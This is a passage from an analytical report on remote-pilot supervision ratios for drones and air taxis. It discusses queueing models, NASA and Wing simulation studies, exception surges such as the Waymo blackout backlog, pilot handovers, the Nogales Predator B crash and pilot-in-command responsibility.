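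In the model, the pilot handles tasks in the order they arrive, but a sensible pilot would deal with an approaching aircraft before reporting that another had left a control zone. Putting urgent tasks first shortens the wait for them and lengthens it for routine ones, but does not give the pilot any more time overall.

### Twelve pilots and their radio calls

The measured call lengths come from a NASA experiment in September 2022. Twelve people with private pilot's licences managed four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. They averaged 5,019 hours in crewed aircraft, but only three held an FAA drone certificate. They communicated with controllers by radio, data link, or both.

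Participants rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. With twelve aircraft, the ratings were close to the top of the scale and significantly higher than with four. The method of communication made no significant difference to the ratings. Responses were much faster by voice than by the other methods, but voice also led to the most errors. Participants often used the wrong callsign or frequency, even with only four aircraft.

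Saephan and Sadler analyzed 1,075 voice calls from this experiment, after discarding 42 that didn't follow the standard pattern. The average call lasted 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. Pilots apparently hurried when they had more aircraft, but saving a second per call does little to offset three times as many calls. In 26 of the discarded calls, the pilot failed to read back the controller's reply, which is meant to catch misunderstandings.

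They then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft from four to twelve, counted the calls and put the arrival rates into the queueing formulas. Utilisation was 0.28 with four aircraft, 0.55 with eight and 0.80 with twelve. The average time to complete a call was 20 seconds with four, 32 with eight and 70 with twelve. In one session with twelve aircraft, the pilot talked to controllers for eleven and a half minutes without a break, while the longest such stretch in a session with four was 59 seconds.

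These delays are shorter than those in the illustration because the simulated aircraft made fewer calls, about one every 206 seconds instead of one every 171. With twelve aircraft, raising the call rate by a fifth lengthens the delay from 70 seconds to nearly five minutes. Small errors in estimating the work per aircraft therefore have little effect on the delay with four aircraft but a large effect with twelve.

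Two simplifications affect the 70-second figure in opposite directions. One is Saephan and Sadler's assumption that the pilot starts each call the instant the last one ends, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Monk and colleagues found that turning to a different aircraft added two or three seconds to a pilot's response. Adding two seconds to every call raises the average time with twelve aircraft from 70 seconds to about 190, but with four aircraft only from 20 to 25.

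The other simplification exaggerates the delay. M/M/1 assumes that a few calls are extremely long, but the measured calls were fairly uniform in length, which makes queues shorter. After correcting for this and for the two-second switch, the average delay with twelve aircraft is a little under two minutes. That is still too long for a pilot who needs permission to enter the next control zone.

Queue length also depends on how the calls are spaced. Among simulated sessions with the same number of aircraft, those with the lowest utilisation often had the longest queues, because the calls came in clusters with long gaps between them. An operator could reduce this clustering by staggering departures, without assigning the pilot fewer aircraft.

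### How busy a pilot should be

Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which performance declined when utilisation fell below 40% or rose above 70%. A pilot's attention can drift when there is too little to do, and an overloaded pilot has no spare capacity for unexpected events. In their simulation, utilisation stayed between these limits for fleets of six to ten aircraft.

That range is a rough guide at best. The sources for the upper limit date from 1978 and 1980, and one is an analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. Saephan and Sadler doubt whether the limits apply to remote pilots sharing their attention among automated aircraft. They also counted only radio calls. If checking flight plans and landing slots took a further 20% of the pilot's time, calls could take up at most 50%, and the maximum would fall from ten aircraft to seven.

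The lower limit on utilisation leads to absurd results when aircraft seldom need help. Suppose one 20-minute flight in 1,000 produces an exception, and each exception takes the pilot 40 seconds. Keeping the pilot busy 40% of the time would then require 12,000 aircraft. No operator should attempt this, if only because one storm could leave hundreds of them needing help at once. Utilisation is a useful guide to how much routine work a pilot can handle, but a poor guide to how many aircraft a pilot can safely supervise when there is almost no routine work.

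### Seventy-six delivery drones

The Wing experiment is the best available test of that second situation. Seven of the company's remote pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator settings were incorrect. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had held their current jobs for one month to four and a half years.

The pilots worked at two screens in a Wing training facility, using the company's delivery software and simulator. One screen showed the drones and a written weather report. The other showed crewed aircraft over a 37-by-20-mile area of Dallas–Fort Worth. The simulated drones took orders and delivered parcels without help. A pilot who saw danger could pause the system, which stopped new launches while the drones already flying finished their deliveries. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers excluded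 that command.

Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, three pilots supervised ten launch sites, which Wing calls "nests", with an average of 27 drones in flight. The other three supervised 24 nests, with an average of 31 in flight. In the second session, all six supervised 24 nests and an average of 76 drones. Both sessions had three uneventful ten-minute periods. Between these were two other ten-minute periods, one in which a single crewed aircraft came near and one in which two did. The weather was bad for the last ten minutes of each session.

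Adams and colleagues estimated workload from the pilots' heartbeat, breathing, eye movements, voice and arm muscles. On their scale from 0 to 100, a score below 20 means too little work and 60 or more means overload. The average scores were 28.5 with 27 drones, 29.4 with 31, and 29.2 with 76. The pilots' own workload ratings were lowest with 76 drones.

A computer model had predicted overload in every session, with averages of about 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one. It calculated the workload of monitoring n drones as

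w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload of monitoring one. The logarithm allows each extra drone to add less work than the one before, but the formula still assumes that the pilot visually scans the drones. Since the model was badly wrong even for 27 drones, its failure is poor evidence about the effect of adding more. The nearly constant measurements are much better evidence.

Eye tracking helps explain these results. Pilots spent about 71% of their display-viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and only 24% on Wing's delivery interface. The number of helicopters over Dallas does not rise when Wing launches more drones, so the work of monitoring the shared airspace was about the same in both sessions.

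The number of launch sites may matter more than the number of drones. In the first session, the three pilots with 24 launch sites clicked, zoomed and consulted their materials a total of 1,031 times, compared with 544 times for the three pilots with ten. The comparison is weak because these were different people whose habits varied widely, but a larger or more scattered service area could give the pilot more to check even with the same number of drones.

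The pilots answered more than 92% of the questions about their situation correctly, but several failed to respond promptly to a change in the weather. The written weather report changed about 52 minutes into the session, and pilots were supposed to notice and pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six had apparently not reacted when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes later, and three still had not after more than five minutes. In the second session, only one of them made the same mistake.

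Most of these failures happened with the smaller fleets, so having too many drones was not the cause. No alert accompanied the new weather report, so the pilots had to remember to look for it. They probably did better the second time because they had learned what to expect. An operator that wants pilots to stop watching should have software read the report and raise an alert.

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm performance. The results are strong evidence that workload does not rise in proportion to the number of drones, but much weaker evidence that one person can safely supervise 76 of them.

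Only six pilots took part, and all of them supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice that could have hidden a modest increase in workload. The larger fleet also averaged about 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify, though workload was similar in both weeks.

No drone developed a fault, and the researchers designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that pilots would not need to pause deliveries. Adding drones therefore gave pilots no more problems to handle, and could hardly have increased their workload unless they were looking at each drone individually. The experiment confirms that they didn't need to, but it did not test how they would have coped if three of the 76 drones had reported failing motors.

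The questions were also easy. Two of the three in each ten-minute period asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or expected its operation to change. The right answer was always "no" until the weather worsened, so a pilot who said "no" without looking would have got at least ten of these twelve questions right. The other question asked for the most erratic aircraft nearby, and in quiet periods any aircraft on the display counted as correct. One pilot failed to name the approaching aircraft during the double encounter in both sessions, and this concern outweighs the reassurance of the high average.

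The test used Wing's own pilots and software, so it was realistic for Wing but less informative about companies with other equipment or newer staff. A second phase was meant to vary factors more likely to cause difficulty, such as the size and geography of the service area. Adams was still presenting the first phase in July 2025, and the team does not appear to have published results from the second by December 2026.

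### Three to five aircraft that need more attention

NASA's 2018 study gave pilots far more to do for each aircraft. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots each flew one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate 40-minute sessions. The aircraft were modelled on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. The pilots sent each aircraft to a site, set up a circling pattern, timed four or five minutes on a stopwatch and moved it on. They also told controllers about route changes. Software warned them about nearby traffic and showed which directions were safe, but the pilots had to choose and send each manoeuvre to avoid it.

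| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a traffic alert | 12 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Conflicts in which pilots lost safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Circling beyond the assigned time | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots kept up well with tasks that had an alert. When only one aircraft had a conflict at a time, the number of aircraft they supervised did not significantly affect their response. But when two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots took about 30 seconds to respond to the second, compared with 17 seconds for the first.

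Performance fell much more on tasks without an alert. No alert sounded when an aircraft had circled long enough or when it was safe to return to course, so pilots with five aircraft left them circling for three and a half minutes too long. The silent weather update at Wing exposed the same weakness. This suggests that an operator should find out which tasks depend on the pilot's memory before assigning more aircraft.

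With five aircraft instead of three, a 67% increase, pilots completed only 36% more missions. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same experiment, reports that pilots rated their workload twice as high with three aircraft as with one, and higher still with five. One participant said, "Five is definitely the workload max", and recommended limiting shift length because the work was exhausting.

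The low rate of lost separation is encouraging, but three events in 265 conflicts are too few to tell whether supervising five aircraft was riskier than supervising one. Rorie and colleagues also removed a sixteenth pilot for extremely slow responses and frequent losses of separation. Removing an outlier can make an average more representative, but an operator deciding how many aircraft to give every pilot has to plan for the weakest pilot on the roster.

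An Oregon State University wildfire study reached a similar result with four aircraft. According to the university's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots supervised simulated large aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant. The aircraft followed planned routes, but the pilots had to send commands such as take-off and answer radio instructions from an "air boss", the person coordinating aircraft at the fire. The pilots also had to keep the aircraft clear of other traffic at an airport with no control tower.

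The pilots succeeded overall, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially if two arrived at once from distant places. Oregon State University gives no scores or number of participants, so the size of the decline is unknown. Adams led both this study and the Wing experiment, which used similar sensors. The contrast between them fits her view that communication is what makes extra aircraft hard to handle. But the two jobs differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the radio.

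In July 2026 NASA and Wisk ran a simulation in which one person supervised three air taxis between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, south of San Francisco (Wisk, 2026). Air traffic controllers used their existing tools and spoke to Wisk's supervisors during both routine flights and contingencies. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reported that Wisk considers three aircraft per supervisor essential to an affordable service.

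The researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload. Wisk says the simulation gave evidence that the ratio is feasible, but none of the measurements appear in its announcement or in the coverage by AIN or by Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. The claim is plausible for routine flights. If each aircraft needed seven calls in 20 minutes, three aircraft would take only about a quarter of the supervisor's time. The contingency results would be much more informative, particularly how long the other two aircraft waited while the supervisor dealt with the one in trouble.

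### Why the numbers differ

Most of the disagreement disappears if one separates work that the whole fleet shares from work that each aircraft adds. A simple way to write this is

utilisation = f + N × r × s

where f is the share of time the pilot spends on shared work, such as watching the weather and crewed traffic. N is the number of aircraft, r is how often each one needs the pilot, and s is how long each task takes. With four air taxis making seven calls each in 20 minutes, the part that depends on N is 0.34. With 76 drones that each need 40 seconds of help on one flight in 1,000, it is only 0.0025. (That exception rate is invented, and the Wing simulation had no drone faults at all.)

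| Experiment | Aircraft per pilot | Routine work that each aircraft added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 | Navigation, timing, avoiding traffic, coordination with controllers | Three were comfortable; efficiency fell sharply with five |
| NASA radio experiment, analysed by Saephan and Sadler | 4 or 12 | About seven radio calls per flight | Workload near the top of the scale with twelve |
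| Oregon State University wildfire study | 4 | Simple commands, radio replies, avoiding traffic | Successful overall, but worse when traffic intruded |
| Wisk and NASA | 3 | Contact with controllers | No measurements released |
| Adams and colleagues | About 27, 31 or 76 | Almost none | Normal workload throughout |

Both views of N are therefore right, but about different jobs. An air-taxi company that keeps ordinary voice radio should expect performance to fall as it gives each pilot more aircraft, and the evidence for going above about four is poor. If it could settle most clearances before departure, as Boeing plans, and cut seven calls to one, that would help more than any improvement in the pilot's display. Twelve aircraft would then take up about 14% of the pilot's time instead of 95%.

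Automation can also shorten the tasks that remain. Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022), in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, compared automated with manual rerouting in a NASA simulation of drone deliveries. Operators responded faster and had lower workload when the software worked out the new route. The military pilots in the 2018 study wanted similar help, such as a preloaded recommended manoeuvre for severe conflicts and mission routes they could set up in advance. Monk and colleagues suggest that an automatic return to course after avoiding traffic could make missions more efficient.

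How many aircraft a pilot can supervise also depends on the commands available. A Wing pilot can respond to bad weather with one pause command that applies to every drone, so the work is the same for 30 drones as for 76. But a pilot with twelve air taxis approaching a closed vertiport may need a different instruction for each. The NASA operators who worried about mock-ups showing ten aircraft likewise imagined having to follow each one on the display.

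Supervising many vehicles can still overload a person when the mission is complicated. *GURU* cites field exercises in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, and that person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Delivery drones, by contrast, all do the same job and never need the pilot to decide what to do next.

An important weakness of the formula is that its terms can change together. A company that doubles its fleet may also enlarge its service area, which gives the pilot more airspace and weather to watch and so increases f. Exceptions may become more frequent in a storm, which increases r just as each one becomes harder to resolve. A ratio based on average conditions will then be too high when the pilot is busiest.

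Delivery companies can reduce N fairly quickly by pausing launches, because most drones already in the air will be back within half an hour or so. Air-taxi companies can also stop departures, but every aircraft in flight still needs a landing place, and in bad weather getting one will probably take more radio calls than usual.

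## When several aircraft need help at once

A storm can cause many aircraft to need help within a few minutes. A remote pilot who is idle for most of the day may then be unable to help them all in time, and the pilot's average workload is a poor predictor of such overloads.

### Why the average misleads

In an example with invented numbers, one remote pilot supervises 20 aircraft. Each aircraft raises one exception per ten flight hours, and each exception takes three minutes to handle. The fleet therefore produces two exceptions an hour, which keep the pilot busy for six minutes, or 10% of the time. If exceptions arise independently, the queueing model that Saephan and Sadler applied to radio calls gives an average wait of 20 seconds.

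Now suppose a storm makes eight of the aircraft request help at once. The pilot handles them one at a time and spends three minutes on each, so the last one waits 21 minutes before the pilot starts on it. If each aircraft needs its answer within six minutes, the pilot can help only two in time, and the other six have to rely on their safe defaults.

The storm hardly changes the operator's averages. If the fleet flies ten hours a day and has one such storm a week, the pilot's utilisation rises from 10% to 10.6%, and the average wait over the week stays under a minute. A manager who saw only those two figures might well assign more aircraft to the pilot.

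The model also makes such a surge look practically impossible. If exceptions are independent, the chance of eight or more arising in a given three-minute period is about one in 4 trillion. A fleet flying day and night would then have such a surge about once in 25 million years, but a real fleet might have several in a stormy summer.

A subgroup of the m:N Working Group is studying this problem and writes the ratio as m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions. In July 2025 it was preparing simulations of how exceptions accumulate into "exception stacks", but had not yet run them.

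### What makes exceptions arrive together

The queueing model assumes that exceptions arise one at a time and at a steady rate, that aircraft fail independently, and that one exception doesn't cause another. It also assumes that the pilot can work normally whatever the cause. Each of the common causes below breaks at least one of these assumptions.

| Common cause | What happens | Assumption that fails |
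|---|---|---|
| Weather | A storm affects many aircraft within the same hour, and each decision takes longer than usual | Exceptions arise at a steady rate |
| Satellite-navigation interference | Every aircraft within range of a jammer loses its signal at about the same moment | Exceptions arise one at a time |
| Network or power failure | Aircraft lose their C2 links while the control room loses its displays or telephones | The pilot can work normally |
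| Closed landing site | Diverted aircraft fill the alternative sites, so other aircraft have to divert too | One exception doesn't cause another |
| Shared software fault | The same error affects every aircraft running that version | Aircraft fail separately |

A shared software fault is especially hard to plan for because it may not show up even in a long record of safe flights. If a program mishandles a particular date, every aircraft running it can fly normally until that day and then fail at the same time.

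One aircraft's problem can also cause problems for others nearby. Petty and Ghatas's *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight* describes a NASA simulation in which one drone's emergency landing takes it across another drone's approved path. In the hardest scenario, a second drone also turns back unexpectedly, and several others have to avoid both. Each of the five participants had only one drone. A single pilot responsible for all five could receive every resulting alert, unless the drones avoided each other automatically, as NASA's were equipped to do.

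### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, an Alphabet company like Wing, runs driverless taxis there.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request for confirmation before it proceeds. These requests closely resemble the rule-based escalation in the FAA's definition of "over the loop."

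In a timeline for California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Fortune described cars stopping in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

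The automation had handled most of the dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 that day. A car needed confirmation only occasionally, but so many cars were meeting dark lights at once that their requests overwhelmed the staff.

In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. That count overstates the backlog's effect because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Even so, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

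A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so city dispatchers, who knew which cars were in the way, struggled to tell the company. They made 31 calls to the hotline, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how many more people it would have needed.

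### What carries over to aircraft

A backlog like Waymo's would be far more dangerous for aircraft that have no safe default when the pilot doesn't respond. A car waiting for help can stop in the road and stay there, though it may block an ambulance. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, and an air taxi needs somewhere to land. If eight air taxis hold while they wait for the pilot, they all use up their reserves together and may then need landing pads at about the same time.

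An operator with five aircraft can reasonably require a person to approve every diversion. With 100 aircraft, the same rule could produce dozens of confirmation requests in a few minutes, even if the software chose well every time. Operators should therefore review their approval rules as the fleet grows, and test them with most of the fleet needing approval at once.

The order in which a remote pilot answers requests also matters. After the power cut, Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. They could miss this if they treated each car separately. The same problem can arise at a landing pad. If an aircraft on the pad needs permission to leave, answering it first may also let the aircraft waiting above land.

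A power cut can also disable the operator's own facilities. Waymo began recalling cars to its depot at about 3 pm, two hours before the surge, because its facilities had lost power. A vertiport that lost power might be unable to charge the aircraft that had just diverted to it.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes two specialists who favour extra permit requirements for large robotaxi fleets. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who extended the fan-out calculation for robots, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. The case for extra requirements is at least as strong for aircraft, because a larger fleet can produce a larger surge in requests for help even if each aircraft is as reliable as before.

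### Reducing the queue

The remote pilot saves the most time when one decision covers many aircraft, as with Wing's pause command. Waymo similarly told its whole fleet to pull over and park. In the storm example, if one three-minute decision covers six of the eight aircraft and the other two need three minutes each, the longest wait falls from 21 minutes to six.

A mistake in a fleet-wide command affects every aircraft that receives it. An order to divert to the nearest vertiport could send six aircraft to a site with two free pads. Before the pilot confirms the command, the station should show what each aircraft will do and exclude from the command any that can't carry it out safely. Marking a blackout on a map is less risky than a direct order because each aircraft still chooses its own response.

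Priority rules help when the aircraft have different deadlines. For example, three aircraft might need answers within 4, 8 and 20 minutes, with each requiring three minutes of work. A pilot who starts with the 20-minute case and ends with the 4-minute one finishes the 4-minute case after nine minutes, five minutes too late. A pilot who takes the earliest deadline first finishes all three in time.

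But the pilot cannot do 24 minutes of work in six, whatever the order. When there is too much to do, the pilot should skip aircraft whose defaults are acceptable, even if their deadlines are close, and help those whose outcomes a human answer would improve most. This depends on the software estimating deadlines and dangers correctly, which is hardest in the unusual conditions that cause surges. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, but gave no evidence of how well it works.

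Operators can also limit the number of aircraft in the air. If a fraction q of the fleet may ask for help together, each request takes s minutes, and m pilots have T minutes to answer them all, the largest fleet they can serve is roughly

N = mT / (qs)

In the storm, 40% of the fleet needed help, each request took three minutes, and the pilot had six minutes to handle them all. One pilot could therefore serve a fleet of only five aircraft, a quarter of the 20 that seemed manageable under the average workload. Serving all 20 would take four pilots, or one pilot who needed only 45 seconds per request. The limit can be less strict if the aircraft's default actions are good, because a late answer then affects convenience more than safety.

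Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the m:N Working Group that European regulators limit flights according to the expected workload, including contingencies. A typical European operation has four drones per pilot, though some have ten.

Pausing launches only after a surge begins doesn't help aircraft already in the air. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. In that time, a delivery company with 20-minute flights could launch its whole fleet more than twice. An automatic pause would be faster, and a forecast can trigger one before a storm arrives. Jamming may come without warning, so protecting against it requires a permanent limit or defaults that work without satellite navigation.

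Reserve pilots are useful in any kind of surge, but they cost money while they wait. The four pilots in the example would each be busy for only 2.5% of an average hour. An operator could give three of them other work, such as planning or training, if they can reach a station within about a minute. At least one station should be in another building with its own power and network connection.

### Sharing aircraft in a team

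In an m:N team, a pilot can hand aircraft to a colleague, which may cost less than keeping reserve pilots. This works well for independent exceptions but poorly for common causes, because a colleague has time to help only if the trouble is confined to part of the fleet. If two pilots share 40 aircraft and 16 of them need help because of the same storm, each pilot gets eight requests and the last aircraft still waits 21 minutes.

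Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* describes a NASA exercise in May 2022 in which 13 pilots, controllers and dispatch specialists discussed 25 scenarios with large uncrewed cargo aircraft. The participants wanted pilots to sit in pods, each covering one region, so that colleagues would already know the local traffic and weather. But a storm in that region would keep the whole pod busy. Pods therefore need relief from pilots in other regions, who will take longer to understand the situation.

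The participants mostly rejected dedicated standby pilots as an inefficient use of staff. They preferred software that tracks each pilot's workload and suggests who could take another aircraft. This would be efficient on an ordinary day, but if several aircraft needed help at once, every pilot might already be busy. Standby pilots shouldn't be ruled out as inefficient without an estimate of how many aircraft could need help at the same time.

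Researchers at NASA's Langley centre also disagree with these specialists about which aircraft to hand over. The specialists would usually keep the faulty aircraft, because explaining the problem takes time, and hand over the ones flying normally. They made an exception for a normal aircraft in busy airspace, because its situation may be harder to explain than that of a faulty aircraft in a quiet area. The NASA researchers plan to hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it.

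The better choice depends on the number of aircraft. A pilot with three aircraft can keep the faulty one by handing over two, but a pilot with 20 would have to hand over 19. The specialists' reason is also weaker for over-the-loop operation, because the first pilot may know little more about the faulty aircraft than a colleague does. Langley's approach is therefore more practical for large fleets, as long as somebody is free to take the faulty aircraft.

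*Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* (Chandarana et al., 2022) reports a NASA experiment that compared manual handovers between pilots with handovers made using a tool for selecting and grouping aircraft. Participants made more handovers when they had the tool and when there were more contingencies. This suggests that pilots use handovers to manage their workload, but more handovers aren't necessarily safer.

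Adding people can also cause confusion. Hately described operations in which adding a second operator caused confusion because the operators' roles were less clearly defined. Each pilot may assume that the other is answering an alert. A shared list of alerts should show who has accepted each one, and reopen it if that person does nothing.

### A handover step by step

The specialists' suggestions and the emergency checklist for the Predator B, a large uncrewed patrol aircraft, point to a sequence like this:

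1. The sending pilot chooses an aircraft, and the software suggests a colleague with enough time and knowledge of the area.
2. The receiving pilot looks at the flight and accepts or declines it.
3. The sending pilot explains what is wrong, what the aircraft will do next and what still needs a decision. Software can fill in most of a checklist, but the receiving pilot verifies it.
4. Both pilots check that the two stations have the same settings.
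5. The sending pilot releases the aircraft, and the receiving pilot confirms having control.
6. The receiving pilot checks that the aircraft responds, while the sending pilot stays ready to take it back.
7. The pilots tell anyone who needs to know, such as a controller or a vertiport manager.

The settings to compare include the aircraft's identity, its current flight plan, the latest clearance from air traffic control, the lost-link procedure, muted alerts and unfinished commands. If the sending pilot has requested a diversion that the aircraft hasn't confirmed, a receiving pilot who doesn't know about the request could send a conflicting command.

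The specialists recommended making planned handovers at a quiet point in the flight, such as shortly before the aircraft enters a new controller's airspace. During a surge, pilots can rarely choose the moment. If each handover takes a minute, a pilot who passes on six aircraft one after another spends six minutes before helping any aircraft. Letting colleagues take cases directly from a shared list is quicker because the overloaded pilot doesn't have to arrange each transfer.

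### The Predator B near Nogales

In April 2006, a hurried handover destroyed a Predator B drone even though its pilot had no other aircraft to look after. US Customs and Border Protection was using the drone to patrol the Arizona border, and it was working normally when the pilot's console froze.

The control room had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the lever controlling the engine's fuel valve on the pilot's console controlled the camera's iris on the other. The lever's middle position cut off the fuel on the pilot's console but was the normal setting for the iris. If the pilot moved control to the camera console, the lever there controlled the fuel valve instead.

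The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching levers before control was switched. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot was in a hurry, didn't use the checklist and left the lever in the middle. Control switched at 3:32:57 am, and the engine lost its fuel. Four seconds later an engine warning appeared on a crowded lower display. The warning tone was the same for every fault, and a technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed.

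The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and thought the second console had frozen as well. The technician shut down the ground transmitter to start the lost-link procedure, which should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route. It couldn't climb without engine power, so it glided below the reach of the radio link and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was injured.

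The crew used the lost-link procedure, which was the default for an otherwise working aircraft that had lost its link, on an aircraft that still had its link but had no engine power. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. Two years earlier, a Coast Guard crew had cut off the fuel to a very similar aircraft while switching positions, but had restarted the engine.

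According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the pilot did not use the checklist and that no instructor was present, although the approval to fly required one. The pilot had 27 hours flying this type of aircraft and had not completed the training modules on handovers. The instructor arrived from another building and saw that the controls were in the wrong position, but by then nobody could restore contact. This supports a recommendation in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) to keep a backup pilot, or someone equally able to ensure safety, readily available.

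The settings for the lost-link procedure had also passed from one pilot to another. The pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet, and the NTSB found that pilots didn't know what path the aircraft would initially take. The setting probably made little difference without engine power, but on another flight it could have sent an aircraft with a working engine below its approved airspace.

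After the Nogales accident, one proposal was to block the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles disagreed. This would have caught the error, but it needs an exception for a frozen console, whose readings may be out of date. A safer check compares the receiving station with what the aircraft reports, such as an open fuel valve or the flight plan it is following. Stations for over-the-loop aircraft shouldn't have a fuel lever, but they can still hold an old flight plan, which the same check would catch.

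## Who answers for the flight

The National Transportation Safety Board traced the Nogales crash to a lever the pilot had left in the wrong position. After an accident in over-the-loop operation, investigators may find that the remote pilot made no such mistake and did nothing because no alert sounded. US law still holds that pilot responsible for the flight. The FAA has proposed to change this for many drones, but not for air taxis.

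### The pilot in command

Under the traditional rule, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* of the US federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the flight and has final authority over how to conduct it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, compares this authority to that of ships' captains in the days of sail and warns that it leaves the pilot nobody else to blame.

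The rule suits a pilot on board, who decides whether to take off, watches the instruments and can reach the controls. Over-the-loop operation removes most of this involvement and control. In Boeing's air-taxi plan, the remote pilot is the legal pilot in command of up to three aircraft but cannot fly any of them by hand. A drone-delivery pilot may be responsible for ten aircraft and not have looked at some of them since take-off.

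### Can this pilot fairly answer?

Someone who thinks the traditional rule is unfair to a pilot over the loop could argue as follows:

1. People can fairly answer for a failure only if they had a chance to know about it and to act.
2. A pilot over the loop can know only what the automation reports.
3. The pilot therefore has no chance to know about a failure that the automation doesn't report.
4. So the pilot cannot fairly answer for that failure.

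The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute either the principle about fairness or the claim about what the pilot can know.

Ship captains seem to be a counterexample to the principle because they answer for the whole ship even while they sleep. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The commanding officer, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. The officers on watch had not called him, although his standing orders required it. The Navy still relieved him of command.

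Benson's position that night was much like that of a remote pilot whose automation fails to raise an alert. But a captain has earlier chances to prevent such a failure, by training the watch officers, deciding who may stand watch and writing the orders about when to wake the captain. The principle still holds, then, if the chance to know and act can come well before the accident. A remote pilot usually has no such powers over the automation. The company chooses the software, sets the alert thresholds and decides how many aircraft each pilot gets, so the comparison with a captain is a better argument for the company's responsibility than for the pilot's.

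A person may reasonably have to explain an accident, or even lose a post over it, without deserving punishment. The Navy, for example, took away Benson's command but eventually dropped its criminal charges against him. The argument is a strong reason not to punish a pilot for an unreported fault, but it gives little reason to excuse the pilot from helping investigators understand the fault.

The claim about what the pilot can know is weaker, because the pilot may have had a chance to find the problem before departure. Boeing's remote pilot reviews each flight plan before accepting legal responsibility. For small drones, US law (*§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*) requires the pilot to ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason", which includes faults that no software will report. The pilot can meet part of this duty before the flight, for example by keeping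 the route away from crowds.

A pilot can find problems when accepting a flight only if there is time to review it. Ten drones on continuous 20-minute flights make 30 departures an hour, so reviewing each for one minute would take half the pilot's time. Three air taxis on half-hour flights make six departures an hour, so the pilot could spend five minutes on each in the same total time. Wing's pilots have no task before each delivery, so they can accept little more than the general condition of the system and the weather. Even a careful review will not reveal a software error that has not yet had a visible effect. The pilot must also be free to refuse a flight, because a signature given under threat of dismissal is little evidence that the pilot found the flight acceptable.

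When a complex system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

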